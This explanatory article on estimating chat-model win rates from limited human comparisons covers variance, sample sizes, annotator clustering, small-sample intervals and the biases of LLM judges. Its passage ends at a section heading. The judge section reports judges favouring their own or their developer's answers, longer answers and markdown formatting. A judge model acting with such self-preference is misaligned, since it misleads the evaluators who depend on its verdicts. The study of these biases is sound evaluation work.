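# Estimating Win Rates Between Chat Models from a Limited Number of Human Comparisons

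## What is a human-preference win rate, and why is it expensive to measure?

A human-preference win rate is the share of prompts on which people prefer one chat model's answer to another's. Companies use it to check whether a new version of a model improves on the old one, and public leaderboards use it to rank models from different companies. It is most useful for open-ended requests, such as a cover letter or a holiday plan, which have no answer key.

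The unit of measurement is one human comparison. A person reads a prompt and two answers to it, one from model A and one from model B, without knowing which model wrote which. The person then picks the better answer or declares a tie. Software shuffles the order of the answers, since some readers lean towards a particular position on the screen. The verdict becomes a score z, which is 1 if A wins, 0 if A loses and 0.5 for a tie. The win rate is the expected score:

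p = E[z]

The expectation E is an average over prompts, the models' answers and the people judging them. The answers vary between runs on the same prompt because a chat model samples its words at random. Changing the mix of prompts or people changes p, even though both models stay the same. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Mistral's magistral-medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

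The same person can also prefer a different answer when judging the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 repeated comparisons.

### A paid evaluation, step by step

*Command A* (Cohere, 2025) describes how a company runs such a measurement with paid annotators. Command A is Cohere's language model for business customers. The annotators wrote most of the test prompts from scratch so that the prompts were unlikely to be in competing models' training data. Cohere asked for prompts with several requirements, such as a request for a summary that must stay under a given length. An older Cohere model helped filter the collection to about 800 prompts: 350 general, 150 on reasoning and 300 on code.

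For each prompt, an annotator sees two answers in shuffled order, gives each a mark from 1 to 5, may label common faults, and only then chooses among five verdicts running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Cohere merges strong and slight preferences and computes

win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

On average, about 65 annotators share a run of 800 comparisons, or roughly a dozen each.

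Command A's win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Preview was 47.2% on general prompts, 30.7% on reasoning and 38.3% on code. The overall win rate is 40.8% if each group is weighted by its number of prompts, and 38.7% if the groups are weighted equally. A customer who never asks for code or mathematics would care only about the 47.2%. These are all valid win rates for different populations of prompts, and the evaluator has to choose the population because no statistical method can.

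### Why this average and not another

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) asked which measures of a model respect both what people prefer and how common each prompt and answer is. Their setting has four parts: a distribution of prompts x, the answers y of the model under test, the answers y₀ of a fixed opponent (the "anchor"), and the probability P that people prefer y to y₀ on prompt x. The evaluator chooses the first three, but P also depends on who judges and under what conditions.

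They impose two conditions. Preference-consistency concerns the simplest case, with one possible prompt and one possible answer from each side: there the measure must equal h(P) for some strictly increasing function h, so that a better-liked answer always scores higher. Prevalence-consistency concerns mixtures. If 70% of prompts come from one source and 30% from another, the measure on the whole must be 0.7 times its value on the first source plus 0.3 times its value on the second, and the same must hold for mixtures of answers from the model and from the anchor. Only one family of measures passes both tests:

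E over x, y and y₀ of h(P)

Intuitively, any population of prompts and answers is a mixture of single cases, so the mixture condition makes the measure a weighted average over those cases. The preference condition determines the value of each case.

Ordinary win rate is the member of this family in which h leaves P unchanged. The choice of h can change which model ranks higher. Suppose that two prompts are equally common, that model C beats the anchor with probability 0.99 on one and 0.40 on the other, and that model D beats it with probability 0.70 on both. D has the higher ordinary win rate, 70% to 69.5%. If h is the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), C leads by 2.09 to 0.85, because log-odds stretch the scale near certainty. Ordinary win rate is easier to estimate, though, because a single verdict is already an unbiased estimate of P, so an evaluator can average verdicts. The log-odds of a single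 0 or 1 are infinite, so estimating log-odds requires repeated votes on the same pair or a further model of how people vote.

The theorem excludes some common measures, such as ranking accuracy on a stored set of answers, which counts how often a model ranks the preferred answer above the other, even if the model would hardly ever write either of them. But Zhang and Ranganath assume that every verdict is a win or a loss, with no ties, and that preferences are the only evidence. Someone who worries most about the few prompts where a bad answer is dangerous also has a good reason to reject the averaging condition.

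### From a sample to an estimate

Evaluators can't put every prompt to every person, so they estimate p from a sample. For example, if 100 independent comparisons produce 50 wins, 12 ties and 38 losses, the sample mean is (50 + 6)/100 = 0.56.

A second batch of 100 comparisons would give a somewhat different win rate, and the variance of the estimate measures how much it changes from batch to batch. The individual scores in this sample have an average squared distance of 0.216 from their mean, 0.56. Dividing that by the number of comparisons gives a variance of 0.00216, and its square root is the standard error, 0.046. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 0.47 to 0.65. About 95% of intervals built this way contain the true win rate. This one includes 0.5, so these 100 comparisons are not enough to show that A is the better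 model.

Bias is error that does not average out with repetition. If the software always put A's answer first, and that position alone added 0.03 to its score, then estimates would centre on p + 0.03 however many comparisons the evaluator bought. Mean squared error combines both kinds of error, as the bias squared plus the variance. An unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.05 has a mean squared error of 0.0025, the same as an estimate with a bias of 0.03 and a standard error of 0.04 (0.0009 + 0.0016). A cheap method with a little bias can therefore have a lower mean squared error than an expensive unbiased one, but only while the sample is small enough for variance to make up most of the error.

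### Estimating, deciding and ranking

The number of comparisons an evaluator needs depends on what they want to know. Cohere reports that Command A won 68.8% of general comparisons against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 50.4% against OpenAI's GPT-4o. With 350 comparisons each, both figures have an interval of about five points either way. That is enough to show that people prefer Command A to Llama on these prompts, and far fewer comparisons would have been enough. But it doesn't show whether they prefer Command A or GPT-4o, and if Command A's true win rate is only 0.4 points above 50%, detecting the difference would take an enormous sample. 350 comparisons are also too few to measure the size of Command A's lead over Llama to within two points.

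The same arithmetic applies when a company compares versions of its own model. Before a last phase of training on style and human preference, an earlier version of Command A won 43.2% of general comparisons against GPT-4o and 30.0% of those on code. The final model won 50.4% and 46.8%. The 16.8-point gain on code is much larger than the noise. The 7.2-point gain on general prompts is borderline if the two runs count as independent samples, since the noise in a difference of two such win rates is about seven points either way.

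Ranking many models is a third task, and the number of pairs grows quickly: 10 models form 45 pairs and 50 models form 1,225. Most rankings avoid measuring every pair by means of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system m a single score ξ and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B))

Only differences between scores matter, and each difference translates into odds. Zhang and Ranganath give an example: if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, then A must beat C with probability 0.778, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5 to one). Votes on two pairs can therefore be used to predict the result for a third that nobody has compared, which reduces the number of votes needed. But this assumes that a single score per model captures people's preferences, which can be false. People may like A's tone better than B's and B's accuracy better than C's, and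 still split evenly between A and C.

Leaderboards often scale the scores so that a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, as in chess ratings. *DSArena* (2026), a leaderboard for AI agents that write data-science reports, has a gap of 133.1 points between its top two models after 2,038 votes across all its models. That gap means odds of about 2.15 to one, or a win rate of 68%. Its 95% interval runs from 72.5 to 195.6 points, or win rates of 60% to 76%, so the top model is clearly ahead of the second but the size of its lead is uncertain.

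### Volunteers instead of wages

The best-known ranking of chat models relies on unpaid votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the website that collects them, which its authors opened in April 2023 as a research project and which is now a company called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, continues the conversation if the choice is unclear, and votes for one model, for "tie" or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models. That would be only about 200 votes per pair of models if the votes were spread evenly, which they are not.

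Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, puts the total at more than 10 million by June 2026. By then Arena had $100 million in annualized revenue from selling detailed analyses of the votes to model developers and other businesses. This revenue varies with how much customers use the service. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

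Votes from volunteers still cost the operator money, because it gives them free access to models in return. Yupp, a rival of Arena, also offered free chat to users and sold evaluations to laboratories. It attracted over 1.3 million users and some paying laboratories, but announced in March 2026 that it was closing because there wasn't enough demand, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026).

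Volunteers also choose their own prompts and whether to vote. Cohere says it runs its own tests because a new model often needs several thousand Arena ratings before its score is reliable, and because users' prompts tend towards simpler topics. Petrova and colleagues object that voters are self-selected and that their judgments rest on very short conversations, which averaged 1.3 turns in Arena's early data. Their own study required at least three turns and had a median of six, but it paid participants £9 an hour.

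### What one comparison costs

Most of the money pays for the time people spend reading. For *HAL* (2026), an experiment in making models sound more human, people recruited online chatted with two models side by side and chose the one that felt more human. They were paid $15 an hour and the median decision took 3 minutes 24 seconds, or about 85 cents in wages. At that rate, 800 comparisons would cost $680 before fees, and Cohere's harder prompts and trained annotators would presumably cost more.

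Longer answers take longer to judge. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds, about seven minutes, just to choose between two long answers to deliberately difficult questions. At the same hourly wage, each comparison would cost $1.75.

Other published prices come from collecting training data, which is a similar task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 70 cents and ten seconds to five minutes per pair. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) arrives at $1.30 to $1.55 per sample by dividing the crowdworker bill of a 2022 project, at least $60,000, by the number of samples it produced. This is a rough estimate of what a similar collection would cost, and it is based on wages from several years ago. Some judgments also turn out to be unusable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 because of incomplete answers,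 failed attention checks or odd behaviour by annotators.

Comparing specialist work costs much more. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare AI models' work with that of human experts on tasks such as spreadsheets, legal documents and slide decks. Each comparison took over an hour on average. With 220 tasks, three outputs per task from each model and three graders per output, the design called for 1,980 comparisons per model. If graders handled each comparison separately, measuring one model once would take about a working year of expert time.

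Producing the answers also costs money, though very little for short chat replies from small models. In *Human or Synthetic?*, generating a conversation and having a language model label it cost one or two cents. Agents that browse, write code and build files use far more computation per answer, and a volunteer has to wait for two of them to finish. Volunteers have limited patience even for ordinary chat. Chiang and colleagues estimated that their site had received more than a million visitors by March 2024, compared with about 90,000 voters that January, though some visitors came to chat with a single model, which doesn't involve voting.

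These costs make it appealing to use a judge, a language model that reads the prompt and both answers and predicts which one a person would prefer. Its prediction, called the judge label, is a number between 0 and 1, on the same scale as z. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives approximate prices per thousand items of $1,000 or more for human evaluation and $10 to $50 for a language-model judge.

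A reward model is a more specialised kind of judge. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes how developers usually train one on human preferences, then use it in place of people while training a chat model. It typically scores each answer separately, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a judge label. Cohere trained one this way for Command A and used it for both training and evaluation. Either kind of judge can label thousands of pairs for the price of a few dozen human comparisons. That many labels reduce the variance of an estimate to almost nothing, but they don't reduce any bias caused by systematic differences between the judge's labels and people's preferences.

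## How many human comparisons does a given precision require?

The number of comparisons needed depends on how much a single score varies and how many of the scores are independent. The simplest design is simple random sampling, in which the evaluator draws each prompt at random from the population, generates one answer from each model and asks a different, randomly chosen person for a verdict. The estimate is the plain average of the scores. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) uses this average as the baseline for measuring how many human comparisons an automated judge can save. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the arithmetic, which is ordinary survey statistics, for language-model tests. Its examples are tests with automatic scoring, but most of the formulas also apply to human comparisons.

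### How much one score varies

Suppose that A wins with probability w and ties with probability t, so that p = w + t/2. A win adds 1 to the average squared score and a tie adds 0.25, which makes E[z²] = w + t/4, or p − t/4. Subtracting the squared mean gives the variance:

Var(z) = p(1 − p) − t/4

For the earlier sample with 12% ties, this gives 0.56 × 0.44 − 0.03 = 0.216, as before. Without ties, the variance is highest, at 0.25, when the models are evenly matched. It falls slowly as one model's win rate rises, to 0.24 at 60% and 0.21 at 70%. An evaluator can therefore use 0.25 for planning before seeing any data.

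A tie option lowers the variance without changing p if the people who use it would otherwise have picked at random, because each tie scores half a point instead of a random 0 or 1. But some people may also use it when they could have picked a winner. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where people compared the look of images, tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7% between annotators, and those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group. Some of them probably declared ties when there was a real difference, which pulls the win rate towards 50% and makes the better model harder to identify.

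### Sample sizes for a given interval

The standard error of the average is √(Var(z)/n). For a 95% interval that extends a distance h to either side, the evaluator needs

n = 1.96² × Var(z) / h²

The table applies this to evenly matched models. The last column uses the 85 cents in wages per comparison from the *HAL* experiment.

| 95% interval | Comparisons, no ties | Comparisons, 20% ties | Wages, no ties |
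|---|---|---|---|
| ± 10 points | 97 | 77 | $82 |
| ± 5 points | 385 | 308 | $327 |
| ± 3 points | 1,070 | 850 | $910 |
| ± 2 points | 2,400 | 1,920 | $2,040 |
| ± 1 point | 9,600 | 7,680 | $8,160 |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many comparisons. The 800 prompts in *Command A* give a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, but the 150 reasoning prompts alone give a margin of about eight. Command A's 51.4% win rate against GPT-4o on reasoning is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from 43% to 59%.

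### Sample sizes for detecting a better model

An evaluator who only wants to know which model is better needs enough comparisons for the interval to exclude 50%. If the true win rate is 55%, 385 comparisons achieve this only about half the time. The interval extends five points either side of the estimate, so it excludes 50% only when the estimate is 55% or more.

The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level: if the models are equally good, the evaluator wrongly declares a difference 5% of the time, and if the true lead is δ, the evaluator detects it 80% of the time. The estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from 50% to count as a detection. For 80% of estimates to get that far, the true win rate must be another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in total. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

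n = 7.85 × Var(z) / δ²

| True win rate | Gap on the Elo-style scale | Comparisons for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 points | 200 |
| 55% | 35 points | 780 |
| 53% | 21 points | 2,180 |
| 52% | 14 points | 4,900 |
| 51% | 7 points | 19,600 |

The middle column converts win rates to the leaderboard scale, on which a 400-point difference means odds of ten to one. A 52% win rate becomes 400 × log₁₀(0.52/0.48), or about 14 points. Near 50%, each percentage point of win rate equals about seven rating points.

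If Command A's true win rate against GPT-4o on general prompts were the 50.4% that Cohere measured, detecting the lead would take about 123,000 comparisons, which would cost $104,000 in wages at the *HAL* rate. With 150 reasoning prompts, the smallest lead Cohere had an 80% chance of detecting was 11 points.

In Miller's worked example, 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference between two models' scores, assuming a variance of 1/9 and no randomness in the scores on a given question. A human verdict has a variance of 1/4, so the table lists 2,180 comparisons for the same difference. These error rates also assume that the evaluator fixes the number of comparisons in advance and doesn't stop early on a favourable result.

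### A new prompt or a second opinion?

An evaluator with money for another 400 verdicts can spend it on new prompts or on second opinions about old ones. Let q be the average score that people would give A on one prompt with its two stored answers. The variance of a single score then has two parts: B, the variance of q from prompt to prompt, and W, the average variance of verdicts on the same prompt. With K people judging each of n prompts, the variance of the estimate is

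(B + W/K) / n

With n prompts and K verdicts on each, the total number of verdicts is N = nK, and the variance of the estimated win rate is (KB + W)/N, where B is the variance between prompts and W is the variance between people judging the same prompt. For a fixed N, this is smallest at K = 1, because another verdict on the same prompt reduces only the error from disagreement between people, while a verdict on a new prompt also reduces the error from the choice of prompts.

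In Miller's example, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. With 400 prompts and one verdict each, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. Collecting a second verdict on every prompt would lower it to 2.0, while adding 400 new prompts with one verdict each would lower it to 1.8.

W is easy to estimate from a small batch of repeated verdicts. Ignoring ties, two people disagree about a prompt with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance of one verdict, so W is half the rate of disagreement. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared the same pairs of images, and two annotators who both picked a winner agreed 83.8% of the time, which implies W ≈ 0.08. If the win rate was near 50%, the 600 verdicts in each 200-pair comparison gave about the same precision as single verdicts on 255 pairs.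 W is probably higher for chat answers. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did not repeat even their own earlier choice in 32% of cases, which would put W at 0.16 or more, although that figure comes from only ten people.

*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) used much more repetition, with all 100 annotators judging the same 400 pairs of an AI answer and a real answer from an online platform. One of the three AI methods accounts for 134 pairs and thus 13,400 verdicts on which answer people preferred. With Miller's values for B and W, the average of those verdicts would have an interval of about five points either way, compared with less than one point for single verdicts on 13,400 different pairs. However, the repeated verdicts allow a detailed analysis of how much people disagree, which single verdicts do not.

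Evidence from real ratings also favours rating new items over rating the same ones again. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had professional translators mark errors in machine translations of 181 documents, with three translators for each document. They simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and checked how often a repeat of a study preserved the direction of every significant difference between systems. One rating on each of n documents consistently gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of n/2. The raters were experts who scored one translation at a time, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to chat comparisons.

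Estimating a win rate doesn't require an accurate average for each prompt, because errors on individual prompts cancel in the overall average. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied a task that does require accurate averages for each item. In their task, a model predicts people's ratings, and the evaluator measures the distance between the prediction and the average human rating on each item. Errors in those averages don't cancel when the evaluator adds up absolute distances. They found that five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures, and that as many as 100 could be the best use of a fixed budget.

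So far, B has included luck in the answers, since a model may write a good answer to a prompt on one run and a poor one on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this luck separately on automatically scored tests and found that it was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, averaging over many answers per problem reduced the smallest significant difference between two typical models from about eight points to between two and four. Software can easily score extra answers, but in a human evaluation every new pair of answers needs another verdict. The evaluator might as well collect that verdict on a new prompt, since that averages over both prompts and answers.

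Lowering the models' sampling temperature, which controls how random their wording is, also makes answers more repeatable. Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the noise. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies across questions, spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each chance becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

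### When the answers cost more than the opinions

Second opinions make sense when prompts and answers are expensive. Let a be the cost of one prompt with its two answers, and c the cost of one verdict. A budget C then pays for C/(a + Kc) prompts, and the variance of the estimate is

(B + W/K)(a + Kc) / C

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on K: KBc, which grows with it, and Wa/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of opinions per prompt is

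K = √((W/B) × (a/c))

rounded to a neighbouring whole number, and never below one. For ordinary chat, with answers at two cents and verdicts at 85, Miller's values give K = 0.2, so one opinion is best. With those values, a second opinion is worthwhile only once a prompt and its answers cost more than a verdict.

Suppose instead that running two AI agents on a task costs $20 and a reviewer charges $5 to compare their work. The formula gives 2.8, which rounds to three opinions per task. A budget of $10,000 then covers about 286 tasks, with a standard error of 2.2 points. With one opinion per task, the same budget covers 400 tasks, with a standard error of 2.5 points. The gain from extra opinions is modest, and it shrinks if reviewers mostly agree with each other.

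When the supply of tasks is limited, the only way to use more verdicts is to collect several on each task. *GDPval* has 220 professional tasks and collects nine verdicts per model on each. With the same B and W, those 1,980 verdicts give at most the precision of about 540 verdicts on separate tasks.

### Many verdicts from one person

Simple random sampling uses a new person for every verdict, but real projects rarely do. Cohere's 800 comparisons came from about 65 annotators, or about 12 each. Someone who likes short answers will repeatedly favour the terser model, so 12 verdicts from that person contain less information than 12 from different people. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual annotators chose option A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time.

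Let ρ be the correlation between two verdicts by the same person on different prompts. The sum of m verdicts by one person has variance mVar(z), plus ρVar(z) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of verdicts. Dividing by the variance of m independent verdicts gives the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance. If win rates vary from person to person with a standard deviation of five points, ρ is about 0.01, and if the standard deviation is eleven points, ρ is about 0.05. With the higher value and 12.3 verdicts per person, the design effect is 1.57. Cohere's 800 comparisons would then be only as precise as about 510 independent ones, and the interval would widen from 3.5 to 4.3 points either way.

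The loss of precision is much greater when fewer people do the same work. If eight annotators each judged 100 pairs, the design effect would be almost six, and the 800 comparisons would give only as much precision as 134 independent ones. An uneven workload has a similar effect, even with 65 people. If five of them did 100 comparisons each and the other 60 did five each, the total would be equivalent to about 190 independent comparisons. Riley and colleagues recommend giving everyone an equal share, though only one of their two datasets supported this.

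Collecting more comparisons can't make up for having too few annotators. With 65 annotators and ρ = 0.05, the interval never gets narrower than ±2.7 points, however many prompts each annotator judges.

Planners can underestimate the required sample if they ignore that each person rates many items, as Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) showed in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They used social-media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20, and simulated experiments comparing a model that matched human raters with a slightly worse one. When they drew new raters for every comment, 500 ratings were enough to find a significant difference in accuracy. When they kept the batches together, they needed 2,500. The factor of five is rough, because the only sample size they tried in between was 1,000. They also measured accuracy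 rather than a win rate.

A clustered standard error accounts for correlation within clusters by adding the products of deviations from the mean for every pair of scores in the same cluster. Miller applied it to tests that ask several questions about one text. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, which is a design effect of about nine. Human comparisons can be clustered by both prompt and annotator, since several prompts may come from one template or user and one annotator may judge many of them. Evaluators therefore need to store identifiers for both prompts and annotators.

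### These prompts or all prompts like them

All the intervals so far treat the prompts as a sample from a wider population. Miller makes this assumption explicitly, treating a test's questions as draws from an unlimited supply. If a company wants to know only how its model does on its own 800 prompts, the choice of prompts adds no noise, and the variance of the estimate falls from (B + W)/n to W/n. With Miller's values, the interval narrows from ±3.5 points to ±2.8, but it applies only to those prompts and the stored answers.

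There is a case in between, where the evaluator draws n prompts without repeats from a finite collection of M, such as last month's user requests. The variance is then

((1 − n/M)B + W) / n

so sampling half the collection removes half of B. Single verdicts don't show how much of the variance is B and how much is W, but second opinions on a hundred or so prompts give a rough estimate.

Wang warns against reporting the spread between repeated runs of a test on the same questions as the full uncertainty. That spread leaves out the noise from the choice of questions. It is the right figure for someone who cares about those exact questions, but most people use a test to learn about a broader ability.

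Reusing the same prompts helps when comparing two versions of a model, as with Command A's borderline 7.2-point gain on general prompts. If both runs used the same 350 prompts, Cohere could subtract the scores prompt by prompt. Prompts that are hard for one version are usually hard for the other, so the subtraction cancels this shared difficulty. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of r, the margin of error on the difference is multiplied by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.3 would reduce it from ±7.4 points to ±6.2, which would make the gain statistically significant.

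### Intervals for small samples

The formula with 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. With few comparisons, the formula can fail badly. If A wins 18 out of 20, the formula gives an interval from 77% to 103%. If A wins all 20, the estimated variance is zero, so the interval has zero width.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated data with known success rates, spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 data points, the standard 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which measures the spread of results across many resamples of the data, also performed poorly. Much of the problem comes from success rates near 0 or 1. For two evenly matched models and 100 comparisons without ties, the standard interval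 contains the true value 94.3% of the time, which is close enough to 95% for most purposes.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval consists of every value of p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p̂ is the observed win rate. It calculates the standard error from each candidate value of p, so it can't collapse to zero or go past 100%. For 18 wins out of 20, it runs from 70% to 97%. The other option is a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that all win rates are equally likely and updates it with the data. After 20 wins out of 20, both methods put the lower end at 84%. A third method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

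The Wilson interval assumes that every score is 0 or 1. Counting ties as half a win makes the interval somewhat too wide, because ties lower the variance. The Bayesian method can handle ties directly. The evaluator adds one to the counts of wins, ties and losses, and draws many sets of three probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution with those parameters. For each set, the evaluator computes the win probability plus half the tie probability, then takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

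With clustered data, the number of clusters matters as well as the number of scores. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors also gave intervals with the wrong coverage when data were scarce, and only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster was accurate across sample sizes. An evaluation with 800 verdicts from eight annotators is a small sample because it has only eight clusters, and an evaluator who can't recruit more annotators should use such a model.

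## Can a language model's verdicts replace human ones?

A language model's verdicts can replace human comparisons when an evaluator only needs to know which of two clearly different models people prefer. They are much less reliable for measuring a win rate or ranking two closely matched models.

### How a judge produces a label

The simplest judge is an ordinary chat model with suitable instructions. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested five such judges on 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. For each pair, a visitor had voted for one of the two answers. The prompt contained the visitor's request and both answers, without the names of the models that wrote them. The judge had to give a justification of up to three sentences, then name A, B or a tie on the last line. Each judge received every pair once in each order. If it named the same answer both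 times, that answer won, and any other outcome counted as a tie. The judge label is therefore 1, 0 or 0.5, like a human score.

The Bradley–Terry formula, a logistic function, converts a reward model's two scores into a label. For example, scores of 2.1 and 1.3 give a label of 0.69, and equal scores give 0.5.

A win rate depends on the fraction of people who prefer each answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer A's answer on every prompt. A judge that always picks the more popular answer would put A's win rate at 100%, while a reward model that returned 0.6 on every prompt would get it right. A reward model's scores therefore have to be calibrated, meaning that people prefer A's answer 60% of the time when the score is 0.6.

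### Why more labels don't help

The average of many judge labels settles on the rate at which the judge prefers A, which can differ from the rate at which people do. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relation for a judge that always names a winner. Let s_A be the chance that the judge picks A when a person does, and s_B the chance that it picks B when a person does. If the human win rate is p, the judge's average tends to

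p × s_A + (1 − p)(1 − s_B)

If s_A and s_B are both 0.8, a true win rate of 60% for A becomes 56%, which understates A's lead but still puts A ahead. Uneven errors are more harmful because they can put the wrong model ahead. If s_A is 0.70 and s_B is 0.85, a true win rate of 55% for A becomes 45%. Collecting 100,000 labels from this judge would only produce a very narrow interval around 45%.

Zhou and colleagues found on early Chatbot Arena votes that the mean squared error of judge-only estimates stayed high, whether the judge was GPT-4 or a reward model they had fine-tuned on votes about other chat models.

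When labels are so plentiful that their noise is negligible, a judge with bias b has a mean squared error of b². The average of n human comparisons between evenly matched models has a mean squared error of 0.25/n. The two are equal at

n = 0.25 / b²

| Judge's bias | Human comparisons with the same error | Wages at 85 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25 | $21 |
| 5 points | 100 | $85 |
| 2 points | 625 | $531 |
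| 1 point | 2,500 | $2,125 |

An evaluator who can collect 300 independent human comparisons should therefore prefer the judge only if its bias is below 2.9 points. The evaluator can't estimate that bias from the judge's labels alone, and it changes with the models being compared.

### Where the bias comes from

A model judge's preference for some feature of an answer distorts a win rate only to the extent that people don't share it. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, reports that both model judges and people preferred longer answers, with a length preference of 17.3% for the judges and 12.9% for people.

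*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured the effect of length by padding 50 answers to nearly three times their size without adding facts. A judge unaffected by length should declare a tie or slightly prefer the original. Llama 3.3 70B chose the padded version 44 percentage points more often than the original, a 72% win rate for padding. The gap was 40 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude Sonnet 4 chose the original 12 points more often. An evaluator therefore can't assume that every judge favors longer answers.

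Formatting had a larger effect. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges strongly preferred the one with markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type). On 30 such pairs, these four chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step reduced its preference only from 76 points to 60. Two annotators are very few, but most of the judges favored markdown far more than they did.

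The **order of presentation** used to be a major concern. In Soumik's test with two identical answers, no judge favoured either position by more than four points, though *MTalk-Bench* found a 4.7% preference for the first position in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Order can still change individual verdicts when the answers differ. In Han and Kim's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same final labels each time they repeated the whole procedure, but its two verdicts on a pair conflicted 14% of the time when they swapped the answers. This effect is easy to keep out of a win rate, because a verdict for A in one order and for B in the other averages to 0.5, and randomising the order achieves the same balance across many prompts.

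**A judge's preference for its own style** is harder to remove. Arena (2026) reports that judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Han and Kim looked for a similar preference for models from the judge's developer. The table's last column gives the gap between judge scores and human votes for those models. The winners column covers the 23 model pairs where human votes showed a statistically significant winner, and counts only those where the judge's labels also showed one.

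| Judge | Rank correlation with people | Right winners | Gap for own developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.78 | 15 of 17 | +10.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.78 | 17 of 19 | +7.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.97 | 22 of 23 | −10.4 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.22 | 7 of 14 | −7.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.97 | 22 of 23 | +15.5 points |

Bias toward a judge's own developer can't explain all of this. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored Anthropic's models 24.5 points higher than people did. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite overrated Google's and OpenAI's models, which were the four that people ranked highest, and underrated all the others. This could happen if it picked the more popular answer every time, which would exaggerate the gaps between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the same pattern, which would also explain why it seemed to underrate Anthropic's models. Claude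 Opus 5.5 doesn't fit the pattern, because people ranked Anthropic's models low and it placed them higher.

Some apparent self-preference also comes from the judge's lack of ability. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer because the reasoning looks right, and it might choose another model's similar mistake just as readily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by using stand-ins of similar ability. The control removed 99% of the measured self-preference on MATH500, a mathematics test, but on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of eleven models still had a significant preference for their own answers.

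The size and direction of the effect also depend on how researchers measure it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, GPT-5.6 Terra's rankings showed a bias of 2.2 in favour of its own answers, but its scores out of five showed a bias of 0.75 points against them. Both results are possible because a strict grader can mark its own answers down and still rank them higher if it marks other answers down further.

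### AlpacaEval and the correction for length

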